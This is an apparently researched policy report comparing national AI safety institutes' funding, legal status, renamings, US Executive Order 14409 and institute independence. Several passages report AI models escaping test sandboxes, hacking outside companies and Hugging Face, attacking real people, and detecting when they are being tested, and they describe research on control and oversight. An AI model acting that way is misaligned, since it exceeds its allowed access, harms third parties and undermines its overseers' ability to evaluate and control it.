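HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an "additional £120 million investment" on 24 October, and the chancellor, John Healey, included it in his Budget four days later. The money is for testing new AI systems, research, and developing technical standards. The standards work is the least expected of the three, since Britain had left it mainly to its AI Standards Hub.

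The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million must last. It would add £30 million a year if spread over the whole Spending Review period, or £40 million a year if spread over the three years remaining from April 2027. With the earlier settlement, UK AISI would have roughly £90 million to £100 million a year.

The increase is easy to overstate because the same Budget paid for several other security projects. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the whole AI package at more than £700 million. This includes £165 million for biosecurity, £70 million for a center to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit. The unit will watch for AI agents operating outside their intended controls and respond to incidents. None of these three sums is part of the institute's £120 million, though the new unit will work on a problem the institute studies.

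Alongside the biosecurity money, OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which will most likely cost them far less than their face value to provide. The Treasury announced no such industry contribution to UK AISI, so its extra money is public.

All these figures are budgets, and actual spending may differ. The overview of DSIT's accounts for 2025–26 reports what the institute produced but doesn't list its spending separately. That makes it hard to work out what a test costs, or whether the institute has become cheaper or more expensive to run as it has grown.

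### The American allocation

The US center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That ratio is roughly right if the British budget is taken as £60 million or £66 million. In late October, Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to $161 million. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million, or about eight times the American budget, and £66 million is about $89 million, or nearly nine times. If the new British money brings the annual budget to between £90 million and £100 million, the American budget will be only about a twelfth or a thirteenth of it.

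The center gets its money through NIST, which Congress funds one year at a time. NIST's research programs draw on an account called Scientific and Technical Research and Services. In the spending agreement for fiscal year 2024, lawmakers set aside "up to" $10 million in that account for the new AI institute. NIST can spend less than that, and the center must compete with the agency's other work, from computer security to the measurement of time, for anything more.

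The center's $10 million would pay for about 33 experienced machine-learning engineers, and nothing else, if each cost $300,000 a year with overheads. Testing also takes a lot of computing, as the 100-million-token attempts in the British cyber tests show. The center works with other agencies, universities and companies, so its budget understates the work done in its name. Scale AI, for example, built the DualChem chemistry benchmark under such an arrangement. The British figure covers more than in-house testing, since it includes over £15 million in grants to outside researchers.

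The comparison still points to a difference in ambition. The United States is home to most of the companies whose models both institutes test, yet it spends far less on checking them. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company has reasons to want a competent government tester, especially one that might save it from dealing with fifty states, but its judgment of the center's resources could still be right.

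The center also has no law establishing it. It works under NIST's long-standing authority to do measurement research and help industry write standards, which gives it a respectable legal basis but little protection in a dispute. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed that person within days. The successor resigned a few months later, and by November the head of NIST was also serving as the center's acting director.

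### Japan and South Korea

Japan's institute is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry that publishes security advice and runs national computing exams. About ten ministries and agencies oversee the institute's work through a council. They include those responsible for defense, foreign affairs, communications and digital policy. Public research organizations also take part.

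With so many ministries involved, the institute became a place to agree on common methods. In September 2024 it published a guide on what to check when evaluating an AI system's safety, and another on red-teaming. It also compared Japan's guidelines for businesses with NIST's risk framework, so that a company following one could see how far it already met the other. A transport ministry and a health ministry can both use such documents. Testing an unreleased model is harder to run across many ministries, because it needs a few people who can decide quickly and keep commercial secrets from most of their colleagues.

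Japan passed an AI law in 2025 that lets the government look into harmful uses of AI and issue guidance. The law asks businesses to cooperate but sets no fines. This suits Japan's AI safety institute, which mainly gives advice. The institute has been limited more by its size than by its powers. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi called for quickly doubling its staff of about 30 and eventually reaching about 200, with Britain as the model.

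South Korea also opened its institute before it had a law. The institute started in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory. A month later the National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act, which came into force on 22 January 2026. Article 12 allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks, which include analyzing risks, developing evaluation methods and standards, and cooperating internationally.

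Unlike the Japanese institute, the Korean one must also support the act's rules for the most powerful systems. Developers must identify and reduce risks throughout the life of any system whose training passes 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, a threshold set by government decree, and report on this to the ministry. The ministry can demand documents, inspect companies and impose fines. The institute has none of these powers, but the ministry needs technical advice to use them.

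A Japanese company can ignore a safety guide it finds unhelpful, but a Korean developer may have to show that it has met a legal duty, so the Korean institute's methods need to be precise enough for a company to follow and for an official to defend if the company objects. Such work takes staff away from open-ended research and can tie an institute to a threshold that becomes outdated. Training compute is a rough guide to a model's danger, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less of it.

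The two countries differ less in practice than in law. Korean fines are capped at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. The Korean government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A Korean company may still comply to avoid a public dispute with its own ministry, but an American company with few Korean customers has less reason to worry about such a dispute.

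### Universities, partners and networks

Singapore gave the role of national AI safety institute to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had begun with S$50 million for research on topics such as privacy technology. The center can appoint academics and doctoral students without fitting them into civil-service grades. It is probably less suited to tests that depend on state secrets, such as the details of a chemical weapon.

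Canada launched its institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and splits the work between a ministry and outside researchers. One part funds independent research through CIFAR, a research charity that also runs much of Canada's national AI strategy. The other funds projects that the government chooses, through the National Research Council. The budget is modest, averaging C$10 million a year, but five years is long enough for a professor to hire a doctoral student and expect to finish the project.

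France set up INESIA in January 2025 without creating a new legal body. The economy ministry and the prime minister's defense and security secretariat steer it. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government unit that analyzes digital platforms. France could start quickly because these bodies already had staff, laboratories and budgets. But their staff work for four employers, and INESIA's priorities compete with each employer's own.

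India's institute, announced in January 2025, relies even more on a network. It has a hub in the electronics ministry's IndiaAI Mission and depends on universities and other partners for research. Ministers wanted tools suited to Indian languages and social conditions, which foreign testers are unlikely to cover well. Most of the mission's budget of 103.7 billion rupees went to computing, start-ups and training, while about 205 million rupees, or 0.2%, was for "safe and trusted AI". Partners can add their own resources, but that sum would not support anything like the British testing program.

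Australia made its institute a unit of the industry department. The government announced it in November 2025, with A$29.9 million and a planned opening in early 2026. The institute's job is to test and monitor AI and to tell regulators where existing laws fall short. Its advice to regulators is likely to matter more than testing before release, because Australia has few frontier developers and most models arrive after their makers have tested and launched them elsewhere.

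### What the money and the law make possible

Hiring is easiest where a government can act without waiting for a legislature. Britain recruited its first team of researchers within months, and a bill to create a statutory body would hardly have passed Parliament in that time. The institute says it works "like a startup in the government", and its leaders have come from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The American center started on a similar legal basis but grew much more slowly, so a flexible legal form helps only if the institute also has enough money to hire.

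How long a budget lasts matters almost as much as its size. Researchers who leave well-paid jobs want to know that their new post will exist in two years, and a test such as a cyber range takes months to build. A four-year settlement allows for this. The American center has to wait for Congress each year, and when Congress misses its deadline, agencies usually carry on at the previous year's level or shut down much of their work. In autumn 2025 a lapse in funding closed large parts of the federal government for 43 days. A British chancellor can choose to reopen a settlement, but an American program can lose its money without anyone deciding to cut it.

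Institutes without a law establishing them have so far survived political change, though a law should in principle help an institute outlive the government that created it. Labour kept the British institute when it replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024, and Burnham kept it when he abolished its department. The American center outlasted Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In Canada, a proposed AI law died in Parliament that same month, but the institute had never depended on it and continued to operate. The sample is small and all these bodies are young, but governments seem to find it easier to redirect an institute than to close it.

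A government can easily redirect an institute when no law defines its tasks. Burnham moved UK AISI to a new department with an announcement, and a prime minister could change or remove its purpose the same way. A Korean president would need a vote in the National Assembly to remove the safety institute from the AI Basic Act. But Article 12 allows the minister to run such an institute without requiring it, and the act guarantees no particular budget, so a hostile government could stop paying the staff without changing the law.

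## How did the American and British institutes change their purpose?

Both institutes still test models for dangerous abilities, but both have dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute once, in February 2025, and changed little of its work. The United States has renamed its center twice and changed its duties more. It has also given the most sensitive cyber tests to the National Security Agency (NSA), which specializes in electronic spying and code-breaking, so the center now does only part of the government's testing.

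| Date | Change | New or lost work | Work that continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Britain adopts the name AI Security Institute | Loses bias and freedom of speech; gains a team on criminal misuse | Tests of dangerous abilities, research on control |
| June 2025 | The US center becomes CAISI | Gains comparisons with foreign AI and opposition to foreign regulation | Voluntary agreements, tests on cyber, biology and chemistry |
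| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan sets the center's tasks | Gains checks on Chinese models for censorship | Tests with American developers |
| June to August 2026 | Executive Order 14409 and its testing framework | The NSA takes charge of a classified cyber benchmark | The center's own agreements |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | A change of wording | The center's existing duties |
| October 2026 | Britain announces new tasks for UK AISI | Gains a larger role in technical standards | Tests by voluntary access |

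### Broad mandates, narrower practice

The American institute began under a broad policy, President Biden's order of 30 October 2023. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), warned that careless use of AI could worsen fraud, discrimination and disinformation, put people out of work, stifle competition and endanger national security.

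Biden's order also used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share their safety test results. President Trump ended that requirement when he revoked the order in January 2025. The institute's own testing continued because it had always been voluntary.

In practice, the American institute had already concentrated on security. Its first draft guidance, in July 2024, dealt with the misuse of powerful models. That November, two months before Trump returned to office, it set up a task force with the defense, energy and homeland security departments to test models for national security risks. The British institute's work also differed from its plans. It had named bias as a priority, but the tests it reported in spring 2024 did not cover it.

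### Britain: from safety to security

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new British name on 14 February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference. He argued that a focus on security would protect people from those who would use AI against the country's institutions and way of life, and would thereby help the economy use the technology. His department announced that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", though Kyle also promised that its work "won't change".

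Both statements can be true only if the institute had been doing little on those subjects. That seems roughly right, at least for bias, judging by its published tests. Freedom of speech is a stranger subject to drop, because the institute had never had any power over what people or models could say. Mentioning it probably served to reassure critics, particularly in Washington, who regarded AI safety as a cover for censorship. Kyle made his announcement three days after the Paris summit, where the American vice president had warned against too much caution over AI.

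Some of the British institute's work did change. The institute gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study how AI could help people commit fraud, child sexual abuse and other crimes. It also planned to work more closely with the defense ministry's science laboratory. These additions moved it closer to the police and the armed forces, which are mostly concerned with people who misuse AI.

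But the institute kept working on the risk that AI systems might act against their users' wishes with no criminal involved. In July 2025, five months after the renaming, it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Its 2026 studies of sandbox escapes and of models that detect when they are being tested are part of the same work. A narrow security agency would have had less reason to support this work.

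Removing bias from the institute's scope still has a drawback. Regulators who oversee how AI is used may find discrimination in hiring or lending, but only after someone has deployed a system. A flaw that affects thousands of later uses may be easiest to find before release, and the government body with the best access is no longer responsible for looking for it.

### The American center's first new name

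On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The institute could not limit anyone, because its guidance was voluntary. But his remarks show that the administration wanted the new name to separate the center from Biden's policy and from the idea of regulation.

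Lutnick's list of duties was closer to the old institute's work than his complaint suggested. The center would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also help write guidance on securing AI systems. The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI signed in 2024 stayed in place.

Two of the duties were a new kind of work. One was to compare American AI with that of rivals, including any hidden weaknesses in the rivals' systems, and the other was to oppose foreign regulation. The comparisons can use the same skills as safety testing. But arguing against another country's rules is trade policy, and it gives the testers a stake in whether their findings make regulation look necessary.

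The institute's vocabulary began to change before it was renamed. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had given the institute's outside research partners a new agreement without the earlier references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness, and had told them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" instead. This was a substantive change for researchers who had joined to work on discrimination.

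### What the AI Action Plan added

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. It gave the center a substantial list of tasks, and most of them required testing:

- evaluate frontier models for national security risks together with their developers and other agencies;
- look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in rivals' AI systems, including possible back doors, when Americans use them in critical infrastructure and elsewhere in the economy;
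- study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions;
- build and update tests related to national security, and recruit leading researchers to do it.

The center's report on DeepSeek two months later followed this list closely. It tested how easily attackers could hijack the models, which the safety institute of 2024 would have had good reason to do. It also counted the Chinese Communist Party narratives in the models' answers, a measure added because of the new purpose.

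The plan also called for the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, to start a program on interpretability, control and robustness with the center. Interpretability means working out what happens inside a model, and control means keeping a model within limits even if it tries to get around them. Both were central to AI safety research before the administration dropped the term "AI safety".

Under the plan, NIST itself was to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that companies use to organize their own checks. So the administration kept safety research on security or technical reliability and cut the social concerns that Biden's order had included with it.

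The plan came with no testing law or large budget, but the center signed agreements with three more developers on 5 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). The administration is unlikely to have sought these agreements if it only wanted to end safety testing.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

On 2 June 2026, four weeks after those agreements, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave other agencies the lead role in cyber testing. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Trump had been expected to sign a nearly identical draft in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed it after inviting AI executives.

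The main dispute was over how long the government could have a model. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted to cut this to 14. The signed version allows up to 30 days, a concession reflected in the headline of Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

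The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* starts by defending light regulation. It argues that the United States leads in AI partly because "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It then sets up a staged system of government review.

The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defense agency) 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for how well AI models can hack, and to set a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term with no other public definition. The order does not extend the benchmark to biology, chemistry or a model's ability to escape human control.

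The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defense officials. The order is somewhat unclear about whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold, deciding which models have crossed it, or both. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads it as both, which would mean the director sets the standard and also judges who meets it.

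While building a model, a developer can ask whether it is likely to count. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The government must protect the developer's secrets while it has the model.

The developer and the government together choose which trusted partners get access to the model. The aim is to let defenders, such as power companies, use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their systems before attackers can use it against them. In the order, Trump also asked agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, and to form a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing the repairs.

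The 30 days therefore come before the partners get access, and public release comes after that. If a developer planned to give partners a model on 1 March, the government could have it from 30 January. The order sets no length for the partners' stage, so it doesn't determine when the public would get the model. It also doesn't require the government to use all 30 days.

All of this is formally voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using its testing section to require a license or permit for new models. But *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A company that hopes for federal contracts, or fears a dispute with the White House, may not feel free to refuse. A small developer with neither concern could ignore the process more easily.

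Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, sees a sharp break with the administration's earlier approach. That is fair if the earlier approach means Lutnick's remarks about standards limiting innovators. But for almost a year, the tasks in the Action Plan had already assumed that the government should examine models for threats to national security. The bigger change in 2026 was that intelligence and defense officials would lead.

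### A secret test with one judge

Developers can't train their models on the benchmark if it stays classified, just as they can't train them on the institutes' private tests. Publishing a test of serious hacking skills might also help attackers.

The drawback is that few people can find a mistake. Liu objects that the order gives the NSA's director overlapping roles with no check by outsiders who have the right technical knowledge. The government will ask to see ordinary models if the threshold is too low, but if it is too high, a dangerous model could go unreviewed and outsiders would have no way to tell. The order allows agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the government decides whether to share them.

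Liu proposes sending the technical assessment to federally funded research centers such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centers already have secure buildings, cleared staff and contracts with the Defense Department, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu admits that using the centers would take extra time and money, but it would let someone other than the NSA check the measurements.

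She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none. Early access to a strong hacking model could be worth a lot to a security company or a bank. Without criteria, a rejected firm can't tell whether it had poor security, lacked a good enough reason for access, or lacked the right connections.

### What the order leaves to the US center

The order does not name the US center. It gives the Commerce Secretary, acting through NIST's director, a consulting role in designing the benchmark and the voluntary framework. BGR points out that Commerce was missing from that part of the May draft, so this role was added later. For the determination itself, the order leaves Commerce off the list of officials whom the NSA's director must consult.

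The center still has much work that the order doesn't cover. It has agreements with developers that can cover biology and chemistry, which the classified benchmark leaves out. It can publish unclassified methods, such as the November 2026 draft on measuring uplift, and work with companies on tests like DualChem. It can also assess foreign models that anyone can download, without waiting for the NSA.

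This division makes some sense because the NSA knows more than a standards agency about how states break into computers, and it can compare a model's methods with classified intelligence. NIST has more experience writing methods that outsiders can repeat. Lutnick's 2025 statement had already limited the center to leading unclassified tests.

But the arrangement weakens the center in the field where models have recently become most dangerous. A developer with limited time before a launch will probably prioritize the agency that decides whether its model is "covered". The center could then get later access or less attention from the developer's engineers, even though its agreement is still in force.

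### The unpublished framework

The agencies finalized the voluntary tests at the start of August 2026. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that a White House official gave no immediate details of the measures or of how the government would report results. The tests looked more urgent because of disclosures made days earlier. Anthropic had disclosed that some of its models had broken into three companies' systems during cyber tests, and OpenAI had reported that an agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

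On 4 August the White House discussed the framework with leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). It had no plans to publish the document. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies that might take part would see the details. Nolan found that smaller AI developers were unhappy with the secrecy. They had reason to be, because they couldn't prepare for a review without knowing its terms, which their larger competitors knew.

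Keeping the framework secret is harder to justify than keeping the benchmark secret. Test questions can lose their value once people know them, but rules about who may apply, how long a review lasts or who receives the results usually do not. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of policy groups asked Trump on 9 September to release the framework. They supported the administration's aim of safe innovation but objected to a confidential process.

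By mid-October the White House had still not published the framework. Conner lists several questions this left open, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question was a practical one for UK AISI, which had lost access in September.

### The Accord, the Force and the third name

Trump held another meeting with AI executives on 29 September 2026. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reports that six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised four layers of oversight, with internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) adds that the White House was considering turning the promises into binding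 rules.

Until that happens, the companies do most of the policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. External audits could still matter if the auditors are competent and free to publish bad news, but they differ from government tests because a company usually chooses and pays its auditor.

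On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the language of federal agencies. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a mind that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but Hiscott and Hendrycks note that the Accord uses the term for AI in general. Trump explained the change by saying "It's not artificial, it's super", as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

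The US center's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, follows this vocabulary. The name doesn't mean that the center has moved from today's models to some future machine. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. The new wording has spread unevenly. By 30 September NIST had retitled its general page on the subject *Super intelligence* (2017), but the page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework". In early December, Giella found that some federal agencies still used "AI".

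A change that matters more in practice came on 4 October, when Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure operators, consumers and religious groups. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026). The other leaders Xinhua names come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office.

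None of the named leaders comes from Commerce or NIST. The center is supposed to be industry's main contact in government for testing, but a company with a serious problem now has good reason to call the Force first. The Force coordinates policy and has no testing laboratory, so it will need outside technical advice. Whether it asks the center or the NSA will be a better sign of the center's standing than the center's new name.

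### Britain's new tasks in October 2026

Britain was adding to its institute's job in the same weeks. In a speech on 12 October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that UK AISI would take "a significant role" in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards (Narayan, 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The government planned to publish an initial list that afternoon of the areas where it wanted progress. Narayan also announced that AI would be a central subject of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

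The standards work changes the institute's job more than its change of name in 2025 did, because agreeing on a standard takes diplomacy and patience as well as laboratory skill. But if developers in several countries adopt the institute's methods, it could influence models it never gets to test.

Narayan compared the moment with 1833, when Britain appointed four factory inspectors because earlier child labor laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The comparison supports the case for hiring experts, but those inspectors could enter a mill without the owner's invitation, and UK AISI has no equivalent power. Although Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", his announcement on standards did not grant one.

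### A retreat, or a narrower kind of safety?

People who see a retreat can point to several losses. Neither institute now treats bias as a central concern, and the US no longer requires reports on the largest models. The US center now also defends American companies against foreign rules. The US government's newest testing system covers only hacking, and the public can't read its terms. The order's definition of a covered model would exclude a model that discriminates against job applicants or resists human control, unless it was also strong at hacking.

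The other reading is that both governments kept the testing that mattered most to them and dropped subjects that made it politically vulnerable. This is plausible in the American case, because an institute with "safety" in its name and links to Biden's revoked order was an obvious target. The renamed center stayed open, signed agreements with new companies and kept testing for weapons risks. Nobody can show that it would have closed under its old name, but the officials who renamed it clearly wanted distance from the policy that created it.

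The British institute has mostly not retreated. It has more staff and money than it had as a safety institute, still studies loss of control, and has just taken on work on standards. It no longer tests for bias, but that was a small part of its work.

The US federal government as a whole has extended its testing, and Executive Order 14409 gives it a defined period of access to the models most capable of hacking, which testers in 2024 did not have. But the center's own position has weakened, because the new authority went to the NSA and the new coordinating role went to the Force. The center published its DeepSeek results, so outsiders could find and debate weaknesses in the method, which they can't do with a classified score.

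## How independent are the institutes of companies and of governments?

Outsiders can't check a classified score, so its value depends on how free the testers were to report what they found. Neither UK AISI nor the US center is legally independent of its government, and both need developers' cooperation to see an unreleased model. In practice UK AISI has been freer, mainly because it still decides what to publish. But in September and October 2026 it lost access to new American models because the White House had asked the developers to hold them back.

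### Six things to check

An institute can be independent in some respects but not others. For example, it could have its own statute but still run out of money, or be well funded but still need a minister's permission to publish. The table covers six aspects of independence as of late 2026.

| Part | UK AISI | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A research organization inside a government department, with no separate legal existence | Part of NIST, with no statute of its own |
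| Money | Public, with a settlement lasting several years | Public, mostly voted one year at a time |
| Head | Civil servants who answer to a minister | One director out after four days, the next after three months; NIST's head is acting director |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary; interrupted in autumn 2026 | Voluntary, under agreements with five developers |
| Publication | The institute publishes regularly but sometimes leaves out a developer's name | White House order to pause reports in June 2026; some reports since |
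| Staff | Leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Head of AI safety from OpenAI; first director left for Anthropic |

The British institute and the US center differ little in legal status. The Labour government once planned to turn the British institute into an arm's-length body, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Such a body usually has its own board and makes day-to-day decisions without a minister, although the minister still controls its budget. The government has not carried out the plan. The Associated Press calls the US center "an independent division of the Commerce Department", but no law protects it from the commerce secretary or the president.

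Their funding helps make both institutes independent of the companies they test. Neither depends on fees from those companies, so a developer can't punish a bad result by taking its business elsewhere.

Staff movement between institutes and developers is harder to judge. Paul Christiano, who runs the US center's AI safety work, used to lead a team at OpenAI, and Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving in 2025. People who hope to work for a developer one day may be lenient with it. But a ban on hiring from developers would exclude most of the people who know how to test a frontier model. It would be more useful to know whether former employees work on tests of their old employer's models, or still own its shares.

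### What voluntary access does to a tester

If an institute finds a serious flaw a week before a launch, the developer will usually be glad to hear about it in private. But publishing the flaw embarrasses the developer, and the institute may lose access to the next model as a result.

Publishing its findings can put an institute's future access to models at risk. Let *B* be the public benefit of publishing, *V* the value of future access, and *p* the amount by which publishing raises the chance of losing that access. An institute that cares only about its mission will publish when *B* is greater than *p* × *V*. Even without any threat, testers who care about safety have a reason to hold back, because they can't find flaws in a model they never see.

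This predicts candid private reports and milder public ones, and the British record only partly fits. UK AISI did not name the developer of DERWENT, the model that escaped its weakest sandbox, but it did name Mythos 5 as the model that attacked real people in July 2026. Developers also publish some of its findings themselves. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, but none from the US center.

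The size of *p* depends on what other developers do. If all the others cooperate, customers and politicians may ask what the one that refuses has to hide. A developer loses less by refusing one institute if it can turn to another respected tester. The growth of private evaluators therefore weakens the institutes' position a little, except on subjects such as chemical weapons, where government testers have secret knowledge that private groups lack.

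### Late and refused access

Developers were slow to keep their first promises. In April 2024, five months after the Bletchley Park summit, *Politico* reported that most of the leading companies had not yet given the British institute pre-release access to their newest models. The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came later that year.

The best-known complaint of 2025 concerned Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google opened the model to the public in March, calling it experimental, but didn't publish a model card (a summary of a model's tests and limits) until some weeks later. In August, *Time* reported that sixty British parliamentarians had signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking safety promises it made at the Seoul summit. Google replied that it was keeping its promises and that outside testers, including UK AISI, checked its models.

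A test after launch would make Google's reply true, but it would come too late to affect the launch. The word "experimental" causes a similar problem, because a promise to allow testing before release means little if a company can give a model to the public without calling that a release.

By the summer of 2026, companies rarely seemed to refuse UK AISI access to their models. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Reuters that the institute saw almost every frontier model before deployment, and that the government would look at regulation if the voluntary approach stopped working. Within about a month, Anthropic released a model that the institute had not seen.

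### The terms that private evaluators won

Private evaluators also depend on developers for access. In autumn 2026 some obtained terms that reduce this problem. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six people from METR, an evaluation nonprofit, now had much the same access as its own employees. The company compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

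OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It has agreements with four outside organizations that test or inspect models: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Even a narrow right to redact can matter a great deal. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so readers couldn't check METR's conclusion against that evidence. METR was still free to criticize Anthropic,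 and it said that an earlier risk report from the company had understated the acceleration.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, because the law requires banks to admit their examiners but doesn't require Anthropic to keep giving METR access. Still, METR has a public promise that its client can't block a report entirely, and a company that broke that promise would damage its own reputation.

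The American government has become less open about its agreements with AI companies. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the center's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation, according to Transformer. The center's staff also have no public assurance like METR's that the White House can't block what they write.

### The White House and the US center

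The center has had more trouble with its own government than with developers. Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, became its director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. If so, Burns's past work at Anthropic contributed to the removal for a reason unrelated to any concern about favoring the company.

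Chris Fall took over and left after about three months. His departure became public on 20 July, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). It is not clear how voluntary it was. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote to the commerce secretary on 13 August that Fall had resigned, but in the same letter cited press reports that the White House had ousted both directors. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director and still held both jobs in November.

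Between those two departures, the White House also restricted what the center could publish. On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes a dispute inside the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public gets to see.

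The center's news list at NIST includes several items from after June: an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, an item on its successor GLM-5.3, a joint test of Moonshot's Kimi K3 with UK AISI, and guidance on preparing for incidents and on measuring uplift. The Associated Press's report in November that the center had stopped publishing its research was therefore too broad.

The center's published work has two limited gaps. Khanna's letter cites reports that its latest evaluations of Chinese models leave out propaganda and censorship, although the administration had instructed it to study both in the AI Action Plan. The center's list also appears to contain no report on an unreleased American model since the joint tests of 2024. Companies and foreign governments can still read its assessment of the Chinese model Kimi, but not its findings on the American models that most of them use.

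Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June, although the Associated Press dates the questions from Congress to August. Budd supported the NSA's new role but asked officials to let the center's research be published "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and that they had warned businesses away from insecure Chinese models. Khanna asked for the reasons behind the two directors' departures, the missing web page and the blocked reports, and set a deadline of 1 September. Two months after that, the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

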